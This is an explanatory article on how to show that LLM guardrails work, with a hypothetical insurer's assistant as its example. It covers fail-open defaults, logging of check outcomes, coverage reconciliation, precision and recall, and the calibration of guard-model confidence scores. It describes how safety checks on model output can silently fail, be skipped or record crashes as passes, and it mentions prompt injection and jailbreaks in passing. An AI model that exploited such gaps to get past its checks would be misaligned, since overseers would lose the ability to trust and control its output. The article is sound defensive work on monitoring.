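# Confidence scores, citation checks and human review as evidence that LLM guardrails work

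## What a guardrail is and what would show that it works

A guardrail is a check separate from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. It examines what a user sends to the model or what the model sends back, and it can block the text, change it or pass it to a person. Companies use guardrails because LLMs sometimes produce text that is false, harmful or confidential.

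An instruction to the model does not count as a guardrail in this sense. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. Assaraf has a commercial interest here, but the distinction holds because a separate program can withhold the model's answer even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

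Many guardrails are themselves language models and make their own errors. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern. When Mozilla.ai tested guardrails on advice for refugees, those that had access only to the text often approved answers with claims they could not verify, such as that a named charity existed.

Company policies often describe human review in one line. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the example "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review", which appears in some form in policies, contracts and vendors' replies to customers. The line may be accurate, but it doesn't specify who reviews the outputs, what that person sees, how long they have, or whether they can reject an answer without penalty. It also doesn't specify when the review happens, and someone who reads a letter after the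 customer has received it can find a mistake but not prevent it. A company could meet this requirement with a reviewer who has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day and too little time to disagree with any of them.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases in which a person formally supervises a system but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is. The EU's AI Act requires more than a person's presence, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it.

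The Mondaq commentary separates three things that people call a "control". The stated control is the promise in the policy or contract. The operating control is the mechanism that carries out the promise. For human review, that means a trained reviewer with the source material, the time and the authority to refuse. Evidence of operation is the record that the mechanism ran in a particular case or over a particular period, such as approvals, overrides, test results or system settings. A company can have the promise without the mechanism if its workflow approves everything automatically. It can also have many recorded approvals from a process that catches nothing. Auditors have long asked separately whether a control is well designed, whether it is in place, and whether it works in operation.

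### An insurer's assistant

A hypothetical insurer uses an LLM assistant to answer customers' questions about policy terms. The assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, working from policy documents that the software looks up and supplies with each question. In 5,000 of those answers, it makes a claim that the documents do not support, and the other 95,000 are sound. For example, it tells a customer that her policy covers a burst pipe in a house left empty for two months, when the policy includes no such cover. The company states that it checks every answer and that a person reviews every doubtful one.

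Unlike the reader, the company does not know the figure of 5,000. It has only the records its system and staff produce, and it has to use them to work out whether its statement is true and whether the checking helps.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 36% reported developing customer-facing applications such as chatbots. Respondents named hallucinations, meaning inaccurate outputs, as the top risk of such systems. Almost half (49%) had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023, but a written policy is little evidence of what an insurer does to carry it out.

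### Detector, threshold, action, fallback

*What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, Bhavsar's guide for the monitoring vendor Splunk, divides a guardrail into components. The detector examines the text and returns a judgment. It may be a simple pattern match that looks for something like a social security number in under 5 milliseconds, or a small language model that takes up to 150 milliseconds. If the detector returns a score, the threshold turns it into a decision. The action is what the system does next, which may be to block, rewrite or redact the text, or send it to a person. The fallback is what happens when the guardrail itself fails. Bhavsar also includes a feedback loop, which uses blocked requests and reviewers' corrections to improve the detector.

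At the insurer, the detector compares each answer with the policy documents and returns a score. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be unsupported, and an answer that reaches the threshold goes to a reviewer.

A high score can mean safe or dangerous, depending on the convention, which can vary even within one document. In Bhavsar's general scheme, a score below 0.15 leads to a block, a score above 0.85 leads to release, and a person decides in between, so a high score means safe. In the same guide's settings for prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions), the guardrail blocks anything scoring above 80%, so a high score means dangerous. Someone reading a logged score of 0.9 therefore needs to know which way the scale runs to interpret it.

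Thresholds and actions can also change how much protection a customer gets, even when the detector stays the same. The content filter that Microsoft runs alongside models on its Azure cloud sorts text into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. A customer can have it filter low and above, medium and above, or only high. With Microsoft's approval, a customer can also choose "annotate only", in which the detector still labels text but the filter blocks nothing. In OpenAI's open guardrails library, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a detected violation stops the request by default, but a developer can suppress the stop and handle the violation in the application's own code. A record that a detector found something is therefore weaker evidence of protection than a record of what the system did next.

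### When the check itself breaks

Detectors can go down, time out, or never start because somebody mistyped a model's name. When that happens, a guardrail that fails open lets the answer go out unchecked, while one that fails closed holds it back. Bhavsar recommends failing closed where safety depends on the check and allows failing open for matters like tone or formatting. Failing closed makes the assistant unavailable whenever the detector isn't working, which is a real problem for a company with customers waiting.

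Products differ in what they do by default when a guardrail cannot run, so a buyer has to read the manual. In the library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes, the request continues and the guardrail returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, which looks the same as a clean result. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure". The term "fail-safe" is easy to misread, because it refers to keeping the application running. A similar library from the security company Mend has the same default but also returns `execution_failed=True`, so anyone who inspects the result can tell a failed check from a clean one.

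Microsoft's filter fails open too. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the ordinary success code, and the only sign is an error message inside one field of the response. By contrast, LiteLLM's Vigil Guard integration returns an error by default when it cannot reach the guardrail, and LangWatch's gateway software replaces the answer with an error message. Operators can switch either one to fail open. One of the security vendor Arcjet's functions also fails open, and Arcjet says that "an ALLOW isn't proof that the rules ran."

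Suppose the insurer's guardrail fails open and its detector is down for an afternoon. Answers go out unchecked during those hours, so the company's claim that it checks every answer is false. The figures may even look better than usual, because the detector raises no alarms while it is down.

### Traces, spans, events and metrics

The evidence for judging whether a guardrail works comes from telemetry, the records that a running system emits about its own operation. The usual terms come from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for such records, and its *Observability primer* defines the main ones.

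A trace records the path of one request through the system. It consists of spans, each of which is a timed record of one step. When the customer asks about her burst pipe, the trace has a span for the whole request and, beneath it, separate spans for finding the policy documents, writing the answer, running the guardrail's check and delivering the answer. A span carries attributes, such as the detector's score, and can hold events, which are time-stamped messages about something that happened during the step, such as "detector timed out".

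Metrics are numbers added up or averaged over a period, such as the number of flagged answers per day, which can be calculated from the traces. They take little storage and are easy to put on a dashboard. But a daily total alone isn't enough to work out which answers the guardrail flagged, whether those answers were faulty, or whether the guardrail checked the rest.

### Why a count of blocked answers is not enough

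An answer is faulty or sound, and a completed check either flags it or passes it. For the insurer's month that gives four groups:

| | Faulty answers (5,000) | Sound answers (95,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | A: caught | B: false alarms |
| **Passed** | C: missed | D: rightly passed |

The error rates are ratios between these groups:

- Prevalence is the share of all answers that are faulty, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). Here it is 5%.
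- Recall is the share of faulty answers that the check flags, A / (A + C).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the check flags, B / (B + D).
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are in fact faulty, A / (A + B).

The table supposes that every check ran to completion. An answer whose check broke belongs in neither row.

A count of flagged or blocked answers is A + B, and it does not determine any of the other quantities. The insurer's dashboard would show 5,000 flagged answers both for a guardrail that flagged exactly the faulty ones and for a guardrail that picked one answer in twenty at random. The random guardrail would flag about 250 faulty answers and 4,750 sound ones, while about 4,750 unsupported claims went out to customers.

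The number of flags can even fall while the checking improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its checks run after the fact and direct analysts' attention rather than blocking anything, but a count of blocks could fall for the same reason. On a synthetic benchmark, the original checks raised 4,002 flags, of which the team confirmed 24 as real faults, a precision of 0.6%. The team then softened the criteria, chose a judging model for each check, and in most cases required several runs to agree before raising a flag. The revised checks raised 88 flags, about 98% fewer, and 43 were real faults, nearly twice as many as before. Earlier, the team had seen the pass rate for factual accuracy drop from 97% to 11% in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the judging model, although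 nothing had gone wrong with the answers.

Recall alone is not enough to show that a guardrail works either, because a guardrail that blocks nearly all harmful queries may also block harmless ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark study of high-risk medical questions, reports that two open-source guardrails, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries. Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

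That gap matters more than it looks, because sound answers usually far outnumber faulty ones. Precision follows from the other rates:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

As an illustration, if recall were 98% and prevalence were 5%, as at the insurer, either guardrail would catch 4,900 faulty answers. The one with a false-alarm rate of 6.4% would also flag 6,080 sound answers, so its precision would be about 45%. The one with a rate of 1.3% would flag 1,235 sound answers, so its precision would be about 80%. If only 500 answers a month were faulty, the precision of the guardrail with the 6.4% rate would fall to about 7%, even though the detector had not changed. A reviewer would then read roughly thirteen sound answers for each faulty one.

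The insurer also can't simply take such rates from a published test. ShieldGemma looks restrained on the medical queries, but on *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compared 18 guardrail models on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for its own guardrail, but cautions that these figures come from a deliberately adversarial test set and so don't indicate rates on live traffic. It also recommends reporting the two figures separately rather than as one score, because a false block takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed violation reaches the user.

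The insurer can get the row totals, A + B and C + D, from its own records, provided that the checks ran. If competent people read the flagged answers, it can also split the top row into faulty and sound answers and estimate precision. It cannot split the bottom row, because no reviewer has looked at a passed answer. With the guardrail that picks at random, the bottom row would contain the 4,750 faulty answers that went out and 90,250 sound ones, all recorded as checked and not flagged.

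## Recording every check, including those that failed to run

The insurer can rely on its totals of flagged and passed answers only if it knows which checks actually ran. For that it needs one record per check, whether or not the check finished. A complete record for the answer about the burst pipe might look like this:

```
request_id      7f3a-0192
check           policy-grounding
check_version   2.3
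score           0.91
threshold       0.80
outcome         flagged
action          held for review
duration_ms     6400
error           (none)
sources         home-policy-2026-03, sections 4 and 9
review_id       R-20418
```

### Why each field is there

The request identifier links the check to one answer and to the rest of that answer's trace. With only a count of checks, the insurer could not tell which answers had not been checked. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends attaching an evaluation's result to the span of the model call that was evaluated, or else including the identifier of the model's response.

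The check's name and version help explain sudden changes, such as the drop in MagicSchool's pass rate after a vendor upgraded the judging model. The version should cover the check's prompt and rules as well as its model. The record should also include the specific model that ran, because a vendor can replace the model behind a general name such as "latest". OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard attributes, has separate entries for the model requested and the model that responded. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has optional fields for the identifier, name and version of the policy behind each finding.

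The insurer should record the threshold with each score. If the share of flagged answers doubles, the answers may have got worse or somebody may have lowered the threshold, and the insurer needs both numbers to tell which. Saved scores also let it work out how many answers it would have flagged at another threshold, without running the checks again. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) language model service, includes a grounding filter. According to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, every result from that filter must contain both the score and the threshold. The filter's scale runs the opposite way from the insurer's, so an answer fails when its score is below the threshold.

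Some checks return no score. The documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model that judges text against a written policy, shows a result of either "violation" or "safe" and an empty score. A log should also leave the score empty, since a zero would look like a very low risk.

The outcome is the check's result, and the action is what the system then did with the answer. AWS also reports these in separate fields. One shows whether the filter detected a problem and another shows whether it blocked the text, so an application can log a problem that the filter found but did not act on.

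The duration shows how close a check comes to its time limit. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that compares factual claims with reference documents, much as the insurer's does. With the default model, OpenAI measured a median time of about 7 seconds, and one check in twenty took more than 43 seconds. With GPT-5, the corresponding times were 34 seconds and nearly nine minutes. Few customers would wait that long, so a company using such a check has to set a limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, at least 5% of checks on the default model would not finish. The error field records why a check failed, using a short, fixed label such as "timeout" or "malformed output", so that an analyst can count failures of each kind.

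The sources field lists the policy documents that the check used, with their versions. Insurers rewrite their policies, so a reviewer who opens the current wording six months later may judge the answer against a text that the check didn't use. The list also helps to reveal when the software looked up the wrong document, in which case an answer can agree with its source and still mislead the customer.

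Knowing which sentence failed would help a reviewer. OpenAI's check can return the supported and unsupported statements separately, but it omits them by default. OpenAI recommends leaving this detail off in production because omitting it cut the median time by 40% on average in its tests.

The review identifier links to a separate record of what the reviewer did. The identifier is blank if the system never sent the answer to a person.

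### What current tools record

None of the tools compared below lists all of these fields. NVIDIA calls each check in its NeMo Guardrails library a "rail". Its *Span Reference* lists what the library's spans contain, and its *Metric Reference* lists the library's counters. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists the figures available in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

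| Record | Score | Threshold | Version of check | Action on the answer | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo rail spans | no | no | no | mark on a rail that blocks | error status |
| NeMo counters | no | no | no | number blocked | number of errors, by type |
| Bedrock metrics in CloudWatch | no | no | yes | number of interventions | errors and throttled requests |
| Bedrock grounding result in the API response | yes | yes | no | blocked or none | none listed |
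| OpenTelemetry evaluation event | yes | no | no | no | type of error |
| OpenAI hallucination check | yes | yes | no | no | message in a general field |
| Microsoft guardrail span | yes | no | policy version, optional | decision and reason | none listed |

NeMo's spans show which rails ran on a request and which one blocked it. Its counters record how many requests were handled, how many were blocked and how many ended in an error. The counters exist only in IORails, an experimental engine that a developer has to choose, and the default engine has no metrics. The request counter goes up when a request arrives, not when its checks finish, so it can't be used to count completed checks.

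Bedrock returns the scores to the application in the response to each call and sends only counts and timings to CloudWatch. An insurer could use CloudWatch to find out how often the grounding filter intervened last March and which version was running, but it would have that month's scores only if its own software had saved them.

OpenTelemetry's evaluation event comes closest to a shared format. It has fields for the evaluation's name, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation and the type of any error. The label is useful because, as OpenTelemetry notes, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. A company that wants to record the threshold, the action and the check's version has to add its own fields.

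This format is not settled. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, work on it began in April 2024 to standardise records of model calls, including details such as the model's name, the amount of text processed and the delay. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) reports that some attribute names changed during the year. It advises companies to translate incoming telemetry into an internal format, so that when a field is renamed they only have to change one mapping, not every query. Wang's employer and Kovrr both sell products in this area, but their accounts of the standard's status agree.

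Pull request 3233, a December 2025 proposal to change the project's files, included a dedicated guardrail span, but the project does not appear to have adopted the span. OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations includes chat, retrieval and running a tool, but no guardrail, and Wang's August survey of the new repository doesn't mention one. Microsoft has published its own guardrail span, with a decision, a reason and any number of findings. It records those findings under a name that begins with "microsoft", so a tool that looks only for standard names will miss them.

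### When missing data look like a pass

In NeMo's IORails engine, a rail that blocks a request sets the attribute `rail.stop` to true, and a rail that passes the request leaves it unset. If a rail crashes, its span carries an error status but also lacks `rail.stop`, so an analyst who counts passes by counting spans without `rail.stop` will include the crashed check.

The spans can also disappear. If the developer hasn't configured a tracer provider, the component that supplies working spans, the software silently discards them all. The library's synchronous `check()` function, which makes the program wait for the result, emits no spans even with tracing on. Its asynchronous counterpart, `check_async()`, does emit them, so a developer who replaces it with `check()` loses the evidence even though the checks still run. An auditor who finds no spans can't tell from the traces whether the rails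 ran unrecorded or never ran.

OpenAI's hallucination check uses a language model, which sometimes returns text that the software cannot parse. The check then returns `flagged=false` and a confidence of 0.0, with an error message in the `info` field. A confidence near 1 signals a likely hallucination, so 0.0 is the best possible score. On a chart of average scores, a run of these failures would look like an improvement in the answers.

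The standard result in OpenAI's library, like Mend's, includes an `execution_failed` field alongside the one for a detected violation. An application that logs only whether the guardrail triggered will not record that a check failed to run. For malformed output, the documentation of the hallucination check mentions only the message in `info`, so a developer should log both `execution_failed` and `info`.

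Bedrock's error rate can also miss checks that never ran. When too many requests arrive at once, Bedrock rejects some of them, and CloudWatch counts these as neither invocations nor errors. An error rate calculated as errors divided by invocations would therefore stay at zero on a day when Bedrock rejected thousands of checks and nothing else went wrong. CloudWatch counts the rejections separately, as `InvocationThrottles`, and whoever calculates the rate has to know to include them.

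Some software is stricter about empty configurations. A guardrail from Pydantic, which makes tools for the Python language, raises an error the first time it runs if the developer has given it an empty list of checks. A guardrail that accepted the empty list would let every answer through and report no problems.

### Five outcomes

The remedy starts with giving every check one of five explicit outcomes:

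- Passed: the check finished and the score was below the threshold.
- Flagged: the check finished and the score reached the threshold.
- Errored: the check started but returned no valid result.
- Timed out: the check returned no result before its time limit.
- Skipped: the software deliberately did not run the check, for a reason that the record gives.

Only "passed" and "flagged" count as completed checks. The other three need separate labels because they call for different repairs. For example, a timeout may call for a faster model, while an error may call for a corrected setting. Applications that use Microsoft's content filter can detect errors by checking the filter's result for an error object, as Microsoft recommends.

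The insurer may reasonably decide not to check "Good morning, how can I help?" against its policy documents. But a rule that skips short answers would also skip "Yes, you're covered", and the insurer can notice that only by counting the skipped answers and reading some of them.

Software can also record a crashed check as a pass if it writes the outcome before the check finishes. In an example in Microsoft's documentation, the code opens the guardrail's span with the decision "allow", runs the evaluation, and then changes the decision to "deny". If the evaluation crashed, "allow" could remain on the span. It is safer to start with "errored" and replace it only when a valid result comes back.

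### Reconciling answers with checks

Recording explicit outcomes does not help when the software never calls the guardrail, because no record is created. So the insurer also needs to do a daily reconciliation, listing every answer the assistant sent or held for review and looking for a completed check with the same request identifier.

The list of answers has to come from a part of the system that does not depend on the guardrail, ideally the part closest to the customer. Many companies route their model traffic through a program called a gateway, but Wang points out that a gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. If some answers bypass both the gateway and the guardrail, a list taken from the gateway will omit them, and the two counts will agree even though those answers were never checked.

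Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals. If the software repeated some checks after a network failure, 2,000 duplicate records could offset 2,000 missing ones, and the totals would still match. When NeMo rejects a request because it has no capacity left, it adds one to both its rejection counter and its error counter, so adding the counters together counts that request twice.

For the insurer's 100,000 answers, the month looks like this:

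| What happened to the check | Answers | Naive dashboard | With explicit outcomes and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| It completed | 97,000 | passed or flagged | passed or flagged |
| It failed, and the software logged a pass | 1,000 | passed | errored |
| It left no record | 2,000 | absent | missing |

The naive dashboard shows 98,000 checks and no failures. If somebody thinks to divide by the number of answers, the result is 98%, which is still too high. Coverage is the share of answers with a completed and recorded check:

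coverage = 97,000 / 100,000 = 97%

The insurer needs both remedies to reach that figure. Matching identifiers finds the 2,000 answers with no record but not the 1,000 errors, because each error has a record that looks like an ordinary pass. For errors already logged this way, an analyst can search for clues such as an unusual number of scores of exactly 0.0, or error messages in a field the dashboard doesn't use. Without such clues, the insurer may not be able to recover the true outcome.

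In all, 3,000 answers went unchecked. If they contained unsupported claims as often as the checked answers did, about 150 had at least one. The number could be higher, because longer answers contain more claims and may take longer to check, which makes a timeout more likely.

Monthly coverage can't show when the gaps occurred, which is a good reason to reconcile every day. If the 3,000 unchecked answers were spread evenly over a 30-day month, at 100 a day, daily coverage would stay at 97%. If they all fell on one day with about 3,330 answers, coverage that day would be about 10%. An even spread suggests a steady fault affecting certain answers, while a one-day drop suggests an outage.

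### Sampling

Companies often keep only some of their traces because storing all of them is expensive. If the insurer kept a random tenth, it would have about 10,000 traces for the month, including about 300 without a completed check. If the errors are labelled correctly, that is enough to estimate coverage to within about a third of a percentage point. But when a customer complains about a particular answer, nine times out of ten the insurer will have discarded the trace. It also won't be able to tell whether a missing trace was discarded or never existed.

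Some systems select which traces to keep after each request has finished, favouring those with errors or long delays. This helps engineers find faults, but it makes failures look more common than they are unless the analyst corrects for the selection. It also gives no preference to errors that the software logged as passes.

The insurer can keep every check record and sample the rest of the trace, because check records are small. At one kilobyte each, 100,000 records a month take up about 100 megabytes.

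### Customers' words in the logs

A customer asking about a burst pipe may mention her address or an illness that put her in hospital. OpenTelemetry warns that the text of prompts and answers is likely to contain sensitive information, and it makes capturing that text optional. An older edition of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any software that captures prompts to let users turn this off, for reasons including privacy and data size. NeMo leaves text capture off by default.

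IORails records the reason for a block only when text capture is on. More importantly, without capture the logs do not contain the flagged answers, so the insurer could not read them later to judge whether they were faulty, or estimate the precision of its checks from the logs. Even with capture on, the span for the whole request contains the refusal message that the customer received instead of the answer that NeMo blocked. A reviewer has to look for the blocked answer in the span of the rail or of the model call.

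Customers' text can also get into a log by accident. In the TypeScript version of OpenAI's library, the standard result of every check includes a `checked_text` field, which holds the text the guardrail examined, so a developer who logs the whole result also logs the customer's words. The gateway vendor TrueFoundry, for which Wang writes, offers a setting that removes request data from exported traces. The setting removes three fields, including a shorthand version of the input, but Wang still advises checking any other attributes a team adds.

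The insurer can keep the text in a separate store and put only the request identifier in the check record. Analysts could then calculate coverage without reading anyone's messages, and a few reviewers would have access to the text. OpenTelemetry supports this with an optional event for prompts and answers, which software can store separately from the traces. Wang recommends writing the policy before turning capture on. It should cover where the company captures text, what it filters out, where the data may go, how long the company keeps the data and who can retrieve it.

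### Retention and alteration

How long to keep the records depends partly on the law and partly on how long mistakes take to surface. The assistant told the customer with the empty house that her policy covered the pipe, and she may not learn that it doesn't until she makes a claim many months later. To investigate, the insurer will need the check record, the answer and the policy wording as it stood when the assistant answered.

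Keeping every conversation for years would create a large store of personal information. One compromise is to keep all the check records for the full period but delete most of the conversation text early, keeping it longer for flagged answers, reviewed answers and a random sample of passed ones. If a customer complained late, the insurer would still lack the text of most passed answers. The software should log each scheduled deletion so that an auditor can tell planned deletions from lost data.

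The records are also worth less if the people they might embarrass can edit them. A basic protection is to let the guardrail's software add records while denying everyone on its team permission to change or remove them. A hash chain can then make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. The program computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

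hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If someone later changes an outcome from "errored" to "passed", the stored hash will no longer match the record. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from that point on. The insurer can guard against this by sending its auditors, or someone else outside the team, the latest hash and that day's reconciliation totals each day. A hash chain protects only what the software originally wrote, so it would preserve the 1,000 errors logged as passes.

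## What confidence scores can and cannot show

The insurer's record for the burst-pipe answer contains a score of 0.91. This means a 91% chance that the answer is unsupported only if about 91 of every 100 answers with such a score turn out to be unsupported. The insurer can find that out only by having people label a sample of them. Software also labels several different numbers "confidence", and they can be wrong in different ways.

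### Numbers that go by the name of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Software can combine these probabilities into one number for the whole answer by multiplying them or by averaging them on a logarithmic scale. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, the product is about 0.36 and the average is 0.98, so the same answer can look doubtful or nearly certain. Both numbers measure how predictable the wording was, so a false claim about burst pipes can score higher than a true one if its wording is more typical of insurance documents.

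Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning has named option C, the model is very likely to write C as its final answer. The probability of that last token then mostly reflects the reasoning before it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many vendors also restrict access to token probabilities.

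A classifier's output comes from a separate model that judges the text. Many guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe text, answer with a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software takes the raw scores *z* that the guard model gave to those two words and converts them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The formula ignores every other word the model might have written. If the model gave 2% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 97% to something else, the formula would return 0.67. The result can also depend heavily on a few words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" was 75.5% for a user message containing only a space and 18.2% for the single word "unsafe", although neither message asked for anything. *Safety Reconstructed*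 (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that guard models' confidence often jumped to near-certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could reverse the verdict.

A model can also output its confidence as a number. In OpenAI's hallucination check, the model that judges the answer returns a confidence score with its verdict. This works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the number is itself generated text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and that the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) may help explain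 why these numbers are unreliable. It reports that models contain well-calibrated internal information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they output (cosine similarity below 0.04, where zero means no relation).

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. If eight of ten answers agree that the policy covers the pipe, the score is 0.8. This takes ten model calls instead of one, plus a way to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also misses errors that recur every time. If the software supplies an outdated policy document on every run, all ten answers may agree and be wrong. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a comparable case, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Two independent runs gave the same verdict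 on 97.5% of text cases, yet the guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 79 out of 100 on text.

A grounding score measures how well the supplied documents support an answer. Bedrock's filter takes the source text, the customer's question and the answer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a source stating that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" would get a low grounding score. The score measures only agreement with the supplied text, so an answer that matches an outdated policy can still score well.

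OpenAI's check flags answers with high scores, while Bedrock's blocks answers with low ones. OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, and AWS suggests the same figure for conversational uses of its newer Standard tier. At that threshold, OpenAI's check would flag an answer that scored 0.9, but Bedrock's would pass an answer with the same score. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make OpenAI's check flag fewer answers and Bedrock's block more. Subtracting Bedrock's score from 1 would make high scores trigger both checks, but it wouldn't make a score of 0.9 mean the same thing in both.

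### Calibration and its error

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Among answers that score about 0.30, about 30% should be faulty. To test this, the insurer draws 1,000 answers at random from those with a completed check, and has competent people label each one carefully against the policy documents. It then sorts them into three groups by score:

| Score | Answers | Mean score | Faulty | Share faulty | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
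|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 600 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.30 to below 0.80 | 180 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.2% | 0.478 | 0.086 |
| 0.80 and above | 220 | 0.85 | 40 | 18.2% | 0.668 | 0.147 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of faulty answers on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated score lie on the diagonal. All three of the insurer's points lie below it, so the score overstates the risk in every group. The scores add up to 337 expected faulty answers in the sample, but there are 50.

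Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in group b − share faulty in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. For the insurer, the sum is 0.054 + 0.086 + 0.147, or about 0.29, which means the score is on average 29 percentage points away from the observed frequency.

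The score is still useful for finding faults, since the top group contains 22% of the answers and 40 of the 50 faults. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The insurer's AUROC is about 0.82 if answers in the same group count as ties. A reviewer who wants to find faults should start with the high scores, but shouldn't tell a manager that a score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of a fault.

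A check can also have a low ECE and still be poor at identifying faulty answers. One that gave every answer a score of 0.05 would have an ECE of zero in this sample, because 5% of the answers are faulty, but it would be no help in finding them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, compared two ways of combining signals, and the one with the lower ECE (0.019 against 0.026) was clearly worse at ranking errors.

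ECE also depends on how the analyst divides the scores into groups. In a wide group, scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low, while a narrow group may contain too few faults to give a stable frequency. *ShiftGuard* puts little weight on its difference in ECE because it had few errors spread over 15 groups. The insurer's middle group has only four faults, so its true share of faulty answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, and the sample can't establish that it is riskier than the lowest group. A published ECE should come with the number of groups and the number of faults.

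### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets of user prompts and model responses. They compared each model's confidence in the verdict it gave with how often that verdict was right. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). They consider anything above 10% poor. Several of the models made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence.

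Calibration also varies with the data, which an average doesn't show. Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard classified the prompts very well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Good accuracy therefore gives a buyer little assurance that the confidence scores are reliable.

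Newer guards can also rank unsafe text well but be poorly calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with others on held-out safety datasets. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best, but its average ECE was 0.138, against 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, and it made more errors with over 90% confidence. Poor calibration can also affect a guard's decisions. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, but its F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was lower, 69 against 78. Lek and colleagues have an interest in their own model, though their finding about the older design agrees with Liu and colleagues'.

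Training can reduce calibration error without removing it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains guard models to respond to meaning more than to wording, cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40% on one dataset but left it above 0.2. Adding a second model to judge the first has not solved the problem either. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, who work at Microsoft, trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct and tested each on a dataset it had not seen. The lowest average ECE was 0.206. The scores still ranked decisions usefully, but the paper advises against reading them as estimates of accuracy in production.

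All of these studies concern harmful or adversarial text, and none measures a check that compares insurance answers with policy documents. The insurer can't learn its own error rate from them, but they give it good reason to test its own scores.

### Confidence that models state in words

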